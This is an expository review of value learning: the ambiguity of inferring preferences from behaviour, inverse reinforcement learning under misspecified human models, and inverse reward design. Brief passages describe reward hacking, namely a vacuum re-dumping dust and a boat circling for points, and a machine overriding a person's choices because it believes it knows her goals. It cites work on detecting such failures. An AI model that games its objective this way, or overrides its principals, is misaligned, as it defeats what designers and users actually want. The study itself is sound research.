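The reversed account differs from the original by only two minus signs, but how much less probable the prior makes it depends on the programming language. If reversing an account adds ten bits, the reversed account becomes about a thousand times less probable. Those ten bits are needed only because "take the highest" is a basic instruction in that language and "take the lowest" isn't. Engineers often write programs that minimise a quantity, and in a language designed for them the penalty could fall on the original account. An engineer who read the reversed program would probably assume that the numbers measured something bad and that the agent was perfectly sensible. We can't tell from the length of a program whether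 a high number is good or bad for the woman.

### Looking for other evidence

An obvious reply is to look at more than one sort of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems so confident.

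In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a blog post about this story, Armstrong agrees that we could ordinarily find out which it is. We could watch how Alice responds when Bob flirts with her, hear what she tells her closest friends, or see what she does after glimpsing his cards. But these observations help only because we already assume a great deal about her, such as that people tend to be sincere with close friends. An agent could want Bob and still act in every situation, including conversations with friends, exactly as a person who wanted money would. Armstrong argues that such an agent wouldn't be human as we understand humans, but that Alice's policy alone doesn't rule out that she is one.

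Asking people what they want does not remove this ambiguity, because a stated preference is another action that the planner produces. If the tea drinker says she loves tea, she may love it and say so accurately, or she may dislike it and always choose badly, including in what she says. We rightly dismiss the second explanation, but we do so by assuming that people usually know what they like and mean what they say.

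The theorem concerns only policies, and two agents with the same policy can work differently inside, so evidence from inside the head can help tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below a half. A reader can tell from the programs which Alice wants money, provided the variable named as her chance of winning really represents that. Brains have no named variables, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

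Armstrong suggests looking for people's mental models of a situation and the labels of better or worse that they attach to its possible outcomes. A commenter on his post pointed out that when Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain contains both his labels and her own, so a researcher would need a rule for telling them apart. The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists wouldn't expect to be able to do any of this within ten years. Armstrong accepts that treating the labels as the person's real preferences is a further assumption. It's plausible, and much easier to accept than the assumption that a woman always says and does the opposite of what she wants.

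Evolution gives an observer only limited help in separating people's goals from their mistakes. Natural selection would surely have eliminated creatures that always chose what was worst for them, but it favours whatever leads to more surviving offspring, which isn't the same as what people want. An observer who took reproduction to be everyone's goal would have to class contraception as a widespread error. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar objection to the idea that our biases are efficient shortcuts suited to our ancestors' circumstances. In principle, many apparent mistakes could then count as rational, but only if human goals roughly matched what evolution selects for, and they say this is certainly false.

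### What people already assume

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Most can tell when a friend is angry, and most agree that drunk people make bad decisions. If behaviour alone can't support such inferences, how do people make them?

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, we share normative assumptions, which we didn't learn from observation and which go beyond a preference for simplicity. These include beliefs about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. If they are right, agreement about what someone values is weaker evidence than it looks, because two observers who make the same assumptions will usually reach the same conclusion whether or not it's true. So will the person they are watching when she thinks about her own behaviour. Successful prediction doesn't show that the conclusion is true either, since the three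 degenerate pairs also predict her behaviour perfectly.

One objection is that the same argument would show that a computer has no files, because the physical state of its disk is compatible with many ways of dividing it up. People solve that problem by agreeing that files are whatever the operating system displays as files, and perhaps we could also agree that people's values are whatever most of their actions promote. This seems reasonable, but the agreement is itself a normative assumption, so it concedes Armstrong and Mindermann's point.

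Armstrong is fairly optimistic for this reason. He describes the task as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests finding out which assumptions people make about each other and building them into machines. The commenter replied that this is no easier than finding people's preferences, because we would also have to infer a person's method of interpreting others from her behaviour or brain. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier but thought it could be done. One advantage is that the method, once known, would apply to everybody. It would presumably work best for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, where our judgements agree most, and less well for an AI system that has goals but makes mistakes no human would make.

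Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, described much of the difficulty in a 2015 blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, we have unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in any circumstances, and we need only find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano argued that this is still hard because, to do better than the person, a machine has to identify which of her actions were mistakes. A more accurate model of her behaviour isn't enough, because even a perfect model of a chess player predicts her blunders as reliably as her good moves, and a machine that used it to play would make the same blunders.

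How a machine judges a person's mistakes also affects how much control it should leave to her. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a person who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The machine that showed her the advertisement could conclude that she likes the product, or that the advertisement overrode her real preferences. Both accounts fit her behaviour in every situation, including those with advertisements. If a machine is confident that it knows her goals and that she pursues them badly, it has a reason to make her decisions for her.

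### Popper's rationality principle

Popper considered a similar problem in the social sciences in *The Rationality Principle*, first published in French in 1967. He argued that social scientists explain actions by describing a person's situation, including her aims and what she knew, and then assuming that she acted appropriately to that situation as she saw it. He called this assumption the rationality principle. He thought it was false, and gave the example of a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is plainly no space. But he also thought it was a good approximation, and advised social scientists to keep it and blame their model of the situation when a prediction fails.

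If the woman unexpectedly takes coffee on Thursday, Popper advises looking for something the model left out, such as a long drive home that evening. This is usually a good way to learn about her, because a detailed model of her situation can be wrong in ways we can check. If we were free to blame irrationality, we could explain any choice she made without learning anything. The principle also includes a rule about what to revise, which Popper had found missing in Neurath.

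However, this rule makes it hard to discover that someone is systematically mistaken. In Ariely's experiment, an observer who always blamed the model would have to find a belief or aim that made it appropriate to pay more for chocolate after thinking of a high number. Perhaps the buyers took the number as a hint about the price. If they didn't, the observer will have invented a belief to protect a principle that Popper considered false. This may do little harm in a historical explanation, where other historians can propose a better model. It's riskier when a machine acts on its conclusions, because the machine may help people get things they never wanted.

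### Modelling particular mistakes

An observer that has to assume something about how people choose can use what psychologists know about their mistakes, but if it assumes the wrong bias it can misjudge what they value. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and still misses the deadline. Most of us would recognise the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An observer that assumes noisy rationality treats equally bad mistakes in either direction as equally likely, so it has no reason to think that the student wanted to finish earlier rather than later. If it instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may conclude that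 the student enjoys writing at night. Shah and colleagues imagine a machine that tries to help by deleting the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) developed a method that uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences together with certain biases, including a form of hyperbolic discounting. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this work also showed that assuming noisy rationality can fail badly when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly.

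For example, suppose that on ten days in a row a man sets out for a salad bar but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An observer assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 and compares the hypothesis that he prefers doughnuts by one unit of reward with the hypothesis that he prefers salad by one unit. Each visit multiplies the odds in favour of doughnuts by e, or about 2.7, so ten visits multiply them by about 22,000. This calculation treats the visits as independent evidence, but they share a cause if the smell of doughnuts tempts him every time. An observer whose model includes temptation will then be much less sure that he prefers doughnuts. That observer can also predict that he would order salad if he had to choose the day before. As with the gym membership, though, testing this prediction wouldn't show which of his preferences should count.

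Knowing about a bias can even make someone's goals easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one is. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, but the observer has to know that the person is an optimist to benefit from this.

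### Which errors do no harm

No list of biases will be complete. Skalse and Abate note that a full account of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. It therefore helps to know which mistakes in a choice model still let an observer infer an agent's values reasonably well.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for several standard choice models, assuming unlimited data. They found that if we only need to know which policy is best for the person in the environment where we observed her, we can assume she is noisily rational even if she isn't. It is enough that she takes every action at least occasionally and, in each situation, takes the best action most often (or the best ones equally often, if several are tied).

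Suppose a woman takes tea half the time, coffee 30 per cent of the time and water 20 per cent. She likes tea best and coffee least, but she takes coffee more often than water because the coffee pot is nearer. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will correctly infer that she likes tea best but wrongly infer that she prefers coffee to water. A machine that relies on these inferences will correctly serve her tea, but if the tea runs out, it will serve her coffee when she would prefer water.

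An observer is guaranteed to rank all the options correctly, including the second-best and third-best, only if they make no error other than assuming the wrong value of β. With unlimited data, an observer who assumes that β is 1 when it is really 3 will think all the agent's preferences are three times as strong as they are, but will still rank the options correctly. After a single cup of tea, however, the assumed β determined whether the observer was nearly certain or had almost no certainty.

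The assumption that she always chooses optimally is much less robust, and Skalse and Abate prove that any error in it can lead an observer to the wrong conclusion about what she values. If she takes tea on most days and coffee on a few, an observer who makes this assumption has to conclude that she likes both equally.

An observer must also be exactly right about the discount factor and about how actions change the world to guarantee that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the real one, whatever the real one is. The café example showed that a small change in the discount factor can matter a lot. Skalse and Abate found this requirement surprising, because researchers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and it is often hard to tell which value an agent used. They also point out that exact agreement is a demanding standard, and that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably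 give similar policies.

### When small errors become large ones

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very slightly wrong model of how the agent chooses can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had already shown that this is possible, but they argued that it is unlikely in practice.

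A proof by Hong and colleagues concerns actions that can vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. The observer sees a few precise actions and chooses the reward that makes them most probable. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, except that if her reward has a certain extreme value, she is far more likely than the observer thinks to take actions very close to the observed ones (a billion times more likely, in the paper's example). Because this range of actions is so small, the assumed and real probabilities are close overall. But the observed actions are in that range, so they are strong evidence for the extreme reward, and the observer misses that evidence completely.

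A real person would be most unlikely to have a quirk that matched the data so neatly. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if an action becomes less likely as some part of the reward increases, it won't become more likely again as that part increases further. Under this condition they prove that

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

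The left side is the expected squared distance between the parameters of the inferred reward, θ̃, and those of the real one, θ*. On the right, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person gets into. It measures how badly the assumed policy π̃ predicts the real policy π*, and is zero if they are the same. The number c is larger when the probabilities of her actions depend more sharply on her reward. So as the choice model improves, the upper limit on the error in the reward falls in proportion to D.

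The limit can still be too high to be useful. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. With two actions, rewards between -1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.88, their formula gives a bound of about 6.7. For comparison, predicting that a fair coin will land heads once in a thousand tosses gives a divergence of only about 2.8. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an extremely wrong choice model, even when the discount factor is nearly right.

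Their experiments are more encouraging than this bound. In one set, simulated people moved around a grid where 30 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction. Each could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or risk passing lava to reach a goal whose value the observer had to infer. Some underestimated how often moves went wrong, and others were short-sighted. Small errors in the observer's model of their behaviour led to only small errors in the inferred value.

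Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated it as the players' real policy. They then tested choice models ranging from one that assumed near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the observer inferred where the players were trying to land.

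These results suggest that better models of human error are worth having. But in each experiment the observer already knew that the person was trying to reach a goal or land a spacecraft, and had to infer only one number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct choice model would single out one reward, which excludes the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so they unsurprisingly find more ways for the inference to go wrong.

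### Learning how people make mistakes

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn a person's biases from data instead of relying on a psychologist's list. This is impossible without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. In one version of the test, they also assumed that what the person wanted was known in some of the tasks. In the other, they assumed instead that the person was close to optimal.

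Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated, like the people considering a gym membership. One was short-sighted, one overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers gave 8,000 demonstrations to a neural network that could learn different ways of planning. They then planned optimally with the rewards it inferred and measured the real reward this earned as a percentage of the maximum.

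On average, the network earned 89.5 per cent when it was given the rewards in 7,000 of the tasks, and 86.4 per cent when it was given none but started from near-optimal planning. The same network earned 79.7 per cent when trained on the assumption that the agent was noisily rational, and 67.0 per cent when trained on the assumption that the agent was optimal. So learning the biases worked better than making the wrong assumption about them.

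The network also planned imprecisely, which lost about as much as learning the biases gained. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning method that correctly assumed near-optimal behaviour earned 98.1 per cent, about ten points more than the networks that learned. But the exact method earned only 8.7 per cent when the demonstrator's actions were noisy. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

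Without the near-optimal starting point, the average fell to 2.6 per cent. Yet this version predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the others did. In new grids, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal and earned 88.5 per cent of the reward. We would expect this from Christiano's argument, since a machine can become better at predicting people without learning what they want. The result was also 2.6 per cent for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with what any of them did. The network may have found something close to the reflex account of the tea drinker, in which the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

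Shah and colleagues had to use simulated people in these tests because they needed to know the real rewards to calculate the percentages. They also acknowledge that real people may have different biases in different tasks, in which case what a machine learned about their biases from tasks with known rewards wouldn't carry over to other tasks.

### People who are still learning

A person's mistakes can also change as she gains experience. Someone new to a film service may watch a romance, a western and a documentary before finding that she likes thrillers. If the service treats all these choices as equally good evidence, it will misjudge her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about such a person from seeing what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

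They first assume only that she is a no-regret learner. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not choosing the best option every time, and "no-regret" means her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. For instance, if her total regret is roughly the square root of the number of choices, it is about 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

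An observer can then find out what she likes best simply by predicting that her favourite is whatever she chose last. If rewards are between 0 and 1, someone who acted on these predictions would miss at most one more unit of reward in total than she does. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to show how much she likes the other options. If she watches thrillers from the first day and never tries anything else, she may love thrillers and hate the rest, or she may like everything equally. She has no regret in either case, and watching her for longer won't show which is true.

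The observer can learn more if the person keeps making noisy choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who is noisily rational about her current estimate of each option's value, and whose estimates gradually approach the truth. She still chooses worse options occasionally, and chooses slightly worse ones more often than much worse ones, so the observer can estimate her preferences from how often she has chosen each option. The researchers prove that the error in the observer's estimates shrinks on average if the person's own estimates improve quickly enough and she doesn't neglect any option too much. The guarantee is weaker when she hardly ever chooses some options, which happens when β is large.

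Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't fit this description, because limited reasoning ability may prevent their estimates from ever becoming accurate. The method also divides by β to turn frequencies into rewards, so the observer still has to know how reliably the agent will choose once she has finished learning.

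## Inverse reward design: a written objective read as evidence

An engineer can avoid having to infer a robot's reward function by writing it herself, but people often write objectives that don't match what they want. A vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dust can score more by emptying its dust onto the floor and collecting it again. In one racing game, a boat went round in circles picking up points instead of winning the race.

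*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. Writing a reward function is behaviour too, and we can interpret it only if we know what situation the writer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass. If the robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought about, her reward function gives the lava no sensible value, and the robot may drive into it.

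### The reward design problem and its inverse

In a reward design problem, a designer has a true reward function, which she knows only implicitly, and a training world, a Markov decision process without its reward. She can choose from a set of proxy rewards, and she has a model of how the robot would behave in the training world under each. She must pick the proxy that makes the robot behave best as judged by her true reward. Satinder Singh and colleagues formalised this problem in 2010. They observed that a robot with limited abilities may serve its designer better if it pursues something other than what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were concerned with designers who have limited abilities and pick a poor proxy by mistake.

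Inverse reward design starts from the proxy the designer picked and asks what her true reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each reward function by a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of steps or of grass squares. The reward for a route is the total of its features multiplied by their weights. If w stands for the true weights, w̃ for the weights the designer wrote and M for the training world, they assume that

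P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β E[w · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a route the robot might take in M when it pursues w̃, φ(ξ) lists the features of that route, and E averages over the possible routes. The formula applies noisy rationality to writing instead of acting. The designer is more likely to write a proxy if it produces behaviour she would actually like in the training world, and β measures how good she is at writing reward functions.

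We interpret ordinary speech in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually take her to mean that some aren't, because she could have said that all of them were. In the formula, a proxy's numbers matter only through the behaviour they produce in training, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour there are equally good evidence for any hypothesis about what Alice wants.

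### Grass, lava and the worst case

Suppose Alice gains 10 when the robot reaches the target and loses 1 for each step it takes. In the training world, the robot can take a six-step dirt path, which is worth 4 to her, or a four-step shortcut that crosses two squares of grass. The observer thinks Alice either doesn't mind grass or loses 2 for each square of it the robot crosses, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. The shortcut is worth 6 to her if she doesn't mind grass and 2 if she does.

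To keep the arithmetic short, assume Alice could have written only two proxies, one that sends the robot along the path and one that sends it across the grass. She writes the first. With β = 1, she would do so with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or 0.88, if she dislikes grass, and e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁶), or 0.12, if she doesn't. The observer should therefore be 88 per cent sure that she dislikes it.

The observer also thinks that the true weight of lava may be −10, 0 or +10, each with probability one third, independently of the weight of grass. No route in the training world crosses lava, so this weight doesn't affect the value of any route there or the probability of any proxy. The three probabilities therefore remain at one third after she sees the proxy.

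Now the robot enters a new world, where it can reach the target in four steps by crossing one square of lava or in six steps by going around the lava.

| | Through the lava | Round the lava |
|---|---|---|
| Lava weight −10 | −4 | 4 |
| Lava weight 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Lava weight +10 | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |
| Worst case | −4 | 4 |

A robot that maximises the average reward goes through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that the weight was 0. When rewards are weighted sums, maximising the average reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so how uncertain the robot is about the weights makes no difference. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round the lava. The prior also matters. If the observer had initially given −10 a probability of one half and each of the other weights one quarter, the average for the lava route would be 3.5, and both robots would go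 round.

Planning for the worst case has its own drawback, because the chosen route depends on where we put zero. If we score each route by how much better it is than going through the lava, the lava route scores 0 whatever the weight, while the detour scores 8, −2 or −12. The detour's worst score is −12, so the cautious robot now drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem and compared three reference points: the robot's starting position, its average behaviour in training, and the other routes available. Average behaviour in training worked best, probably because their test worlds were much like their training worlds.

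### The proxies she didn't write

Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average of the features the robot produces in training when it pursues w̃. The normalising constant Z(w) sums exp(β w · φ) over every proxy Alice could have written, where φ stands for the features each proxy produces. We can't drop Z(w) because its value depends on w.

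In the grass example, Z(w) had two terms. If a reward function has six weights and each can take ten values, Z(w) has a million terms, one for each possible proxy, and a computer has to solve a planning problem for each proxy to find out how the robot would behave. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, they added up the terms for a random sample of proxies. In the other, they computed how the robot would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treated this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and applied inverse reinforcement learning. Under this second approximation, her reward function provides about as much evidence as a set of demonstrations in the training world, and it leaves the same ambiguities.

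### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot looks for a target. The training worlds were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test worlds were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The researchers compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case, and measured how often each encountered lava.

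In one condition, the robot could recognise lava, but the proxy's weight for it was arbitrary because nothing in training depended on it. Another condition imitated the boat that chased points. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test the first registered lava as grass and the second registered it as a target. A literal robot whose proxy relied on the second sensor might head for the lava. Inverse reward design treats a reward that relies on the first sensor as equally likely, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In both conditions, the robots that used inverse reward design encountered lava less often than the literal one.

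The other two conditions were harder because the robot had no indicator for lava. It received 50 noisy numbers about each square, and the designer's proxy gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted this proxy directly to the noisy numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, the results were close to those in the easier conditions. When they instead had a program classify every square as dirt, grass or target before fitting the proxy, all the methods did much worse. The program had to put lava in one of the three categories, and there was a fair chance it would call at least one lava square a target.

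These experiments show that the method can prevent a predictable kind of accident. But the only unfamiliar thing in Lavaland was lava, which was bad, so a robot that avoided everything new without reasoning about Alice would presumably have done well too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to use uncertainty less drastically, by slowing the robot's learning wherever the proxy is likely to be wrong.

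They also point out that the method can't work unless the true reward, or something close to it, is among the hypotheses. If a robot perceives terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three matches what Alice wants. Researchers still commonly use weighted sums to keep the inference manageable, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

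Another limit is that the model treats a designer's errors as unsystematic. An engineer who always forgets about noise will write proxies that produce noisy robots in every training world, and an observer using this model will conclude that she doesn't mind noise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and tests with human designers to later work. In their Lavaland experiments, they picked the proxies themselves, some at random.

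### Putting people in the designer's place

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, recruited people to design reward functions. Thirty people used sliders to set the reward weights for a robot crossing a grid, and sixty did the same for a robot arm moving near a table, a vase and a person. Each participant wrote one reward function for a whole set of environments and a separate one for each environment. The researchers treated the separate functions as independent evidence about a single true reward and combined them using the formula from inverse reward design.

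Writing separate functions took 51 per cent less time on average, and the combined result had 70 per cent less regret in new environments. In the grid study, Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single function participants wrote for all the environments, and this gave lower regret than taking that function literally. The participants were not expressing goals of their own, because the researchers needed a known true reward to calculate regret. They showed participants the route they wanted and asked for weights that would produce it.

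A further study with eighty people varied how many reward functions would produce the desired route. When there were few, people took longer to find one, but the one they found worked better in new environments. The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where many rewards can fit the same behaviour. If only a few fit, a designer who has found one has probably come close to the right one.

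A designer's final answer also gives little evidence of how she ranks the options she rejected. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice adjusts its reward function until it picks a $7 direct flight. She would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to include this because the best flight in training is a daytime one. Later the program buys a cheap overnight flight. To prevent this, Mindermann and colleagues have the program ask her to choose between two reward functions. Neither is right, but one picks a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. If the flights are otherwise alike and she chooses the second, she would evidently pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

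Their method chooses each question to provide as much information as possible about the true reward. In simulations, after as few as five questions, even random questions with few options led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Well-chosen questions did better still. But a program answered the questions, using exactly the value of β that the method assumed. Mindermann and colleagues also concede that questions about flights or routes can't reveal the weight of a feature that never occurs in training, so the robot would learn nothing about lava from Alice's answers about grass.

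The robot can learn how the designer values lava only if someone shows her an environment that contains it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot search a large collection of environments for the one where her next reward function would be most informative. She revises the function to work there, and the robot treats every version as evidence of what she wants. In a simulation of a car changing lanes, this method found the true reward faster than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded roads. One proposed environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function made the car crash. However, He and Dragan warn that robots may still fail in situations very different from any in the collection.

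He and Dragan also tested their method with fourteen robotics experts, who designed rewards for the driving they preferred. This was closer to real design work, but nobody knew the true reward, so the researchers couldn't calculate regret. Instead, they counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions and leaving the road, and their method produced the fewest. The count is an imperfect substitute because it leaves out behaviour such as tailgating. Some of the drives that the experts rated as the worst failures involved no violations, only near misses.

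### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Reward functions are only one of the things people produce that may show what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a robot can interpret many kinds of feedback in the same way, as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. Since a reward function scores the robot's routes, and not sentences or button presses, the robot also needs a grounding function, ψ, that translates each option into a route or a range of routes. In the simplest case

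P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where c is the person's choice, C is the set of options and r is a hypothesis about her reward. Jeon and colleagues work out the options and the translation for existing kinds of feedback, including these:

| What the person does | What else she could have done | What the robot takes it to stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrate any other route | The route she demonstrated |
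| Switches the robot off | Leave it on | The route so far, then standing still |
| Gives an instruction | Give another instruction | Any route that fits the instruction |
| Punishes the robot | Reward it | The route she had expected |
| Leaves a room in a certain state | Leave it in another state | Any past actions that could have led to that state |
| Writes a proxy reward | Write another proxy | The robot's behaviour in training |

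Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design are both special cases of reading a person's feedback as a choice among options. A robot told "Do not go into the water" shouldn't just stand still, because someone who wanted that could have said so. A robot can also combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, if they are independent given the person's reward. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful once the robot had a rough idea of the reward.

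They suggest that even the type of feedback is informative. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it or spoken to it, so she presumably thought that stopping it was more appropriate. Much ordinary behaviour therefore becomes evidence, including behaviour that nobody intended as a message. In one of their examples, a robot arrives in a house with a spotless carpet and infers that the residents avoid walking on it, which would be wrong if they had bought the carpet that morning.

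A particular weakness is that in most of these cases the robot has to guess which options the person considered. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who assumed that the route she showed the robot had to end at the goal, and her best such route was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed she had also considered routes that ended elsewhere, including one with no lava, so it inferred badly wrong rewards. Someone who writes a reward function also considers only the functions that occur to her. If she writes one the robot had ruled out, the robot can detect its mistake, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on some safe behaviour. But it can't detect the mistake this way if it assumes she considered more options than she did. Jeon and colleagues accept that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

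### When a language model writes the reward

By 2026, the designer of a reward function was often a program. *RDA* (2026) redefines the reward design problem so that a person supplies an instruction, such as a text or a video, and a system writes the reward function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes candidate reward functions and works out how to score them from a description of the task. The average candidate fails, so finding a good one takes several runs.

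This is a problem for inverse reward design, which assumes that a proxy works well at least in the setting its author had in mind. If the average candidate fails even there, β is low for a single attempt and the proxy is weak evidence. Choosing the best of many candidates should help, but only if the system's scores reflect what the person wants. The errors may also be systematic, since *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) identifies specific ways rewards written by language models go wrong.

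Treating the person's instruction as the evidence may make more sense. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) compares a user's prompt to a proxy reward, because the prompt leaves out requirements she took for granted and alternatives she had already rejected. A program can therefore satisfy every word of the prompt and still not do what she wanted. To apply inverse reward design here, though, an observer would need to know what situations the user was imagining when she typed the prompt, and those usually exist only in her head, whereas Alice's training world is stored on a computer.

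### Two readings of the same number

Suppose Alice's reward function includes a penalty of 10 for lava, although her training world contains none. Inverse reward design ignores the number, because any other would have produced the same behaviour in training. Most of us would think she chose it for a reason. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a proxy as an approximation to the true reward, and assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. An observer who assumed this would take the penalty as evidence that Alice dislikes lava. That would be a mistake if her software had filled in the number by default. The file looks the same either way, so reading it won't show whether she chose the number.

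Interpreting a written objective therefore depends on theory as much as interpreting a hand movement does. Even taking the objective literally assumes, implausibly, that its author considered every situation the robot will ever meet. Inverse reward design replaces this assumption with ones that other people can examine, about the training world, the proxies the author could have written, how the robot plans and the value of β. If engineers keep a record of the training world along with the reward function, as Boyd recommends for scientific data, anyone can change an assumption and see how much the inferred reward changes.

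This shows how much depends on an assumption, but not whether it is true. The assumption that β is positive makes no difference to the fit, because β and w appear in the formula only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. Alice's proxy is therefore just as probable if she loves grass, hates her robot reaching its target, and tends to write reward functions that produce the behaviour she likes least. This matches the reversed account of the tea drinker, and inverse reward design excludes it only by assuming that β is positive.

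## Whether people have settled preferences for behaviour to show

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer knows what she wants, at least implicitly, but fails to write it down. The other methods also assume that fairly stable values lie behind a person's behaviour. If people sometimes have no such values until someone asks, then in those cases even a perfect model of how they choose won't help the observer, because there are no values to recover.

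### Answers without opinions

Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans three times for their views on a list of political issues. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, reported that on a typical issue only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered at random.

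Converse suspected that many people had no opinion on these issues and answered anyway. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. To test the idea, he assumed that everyone either held a fixed opinion or answered at random. Anybody who changed sides between the first and second interviews must then have been answering at random, so their second answer should not predict their third. Those who gave the same answer twice would include both people with fixed opinions and people who had repeated themselves by chance. On the question of whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the answers fitted this prediction almost perfectly. On the other questions, the fit was close enough to suggest that few people had really changed their minds.

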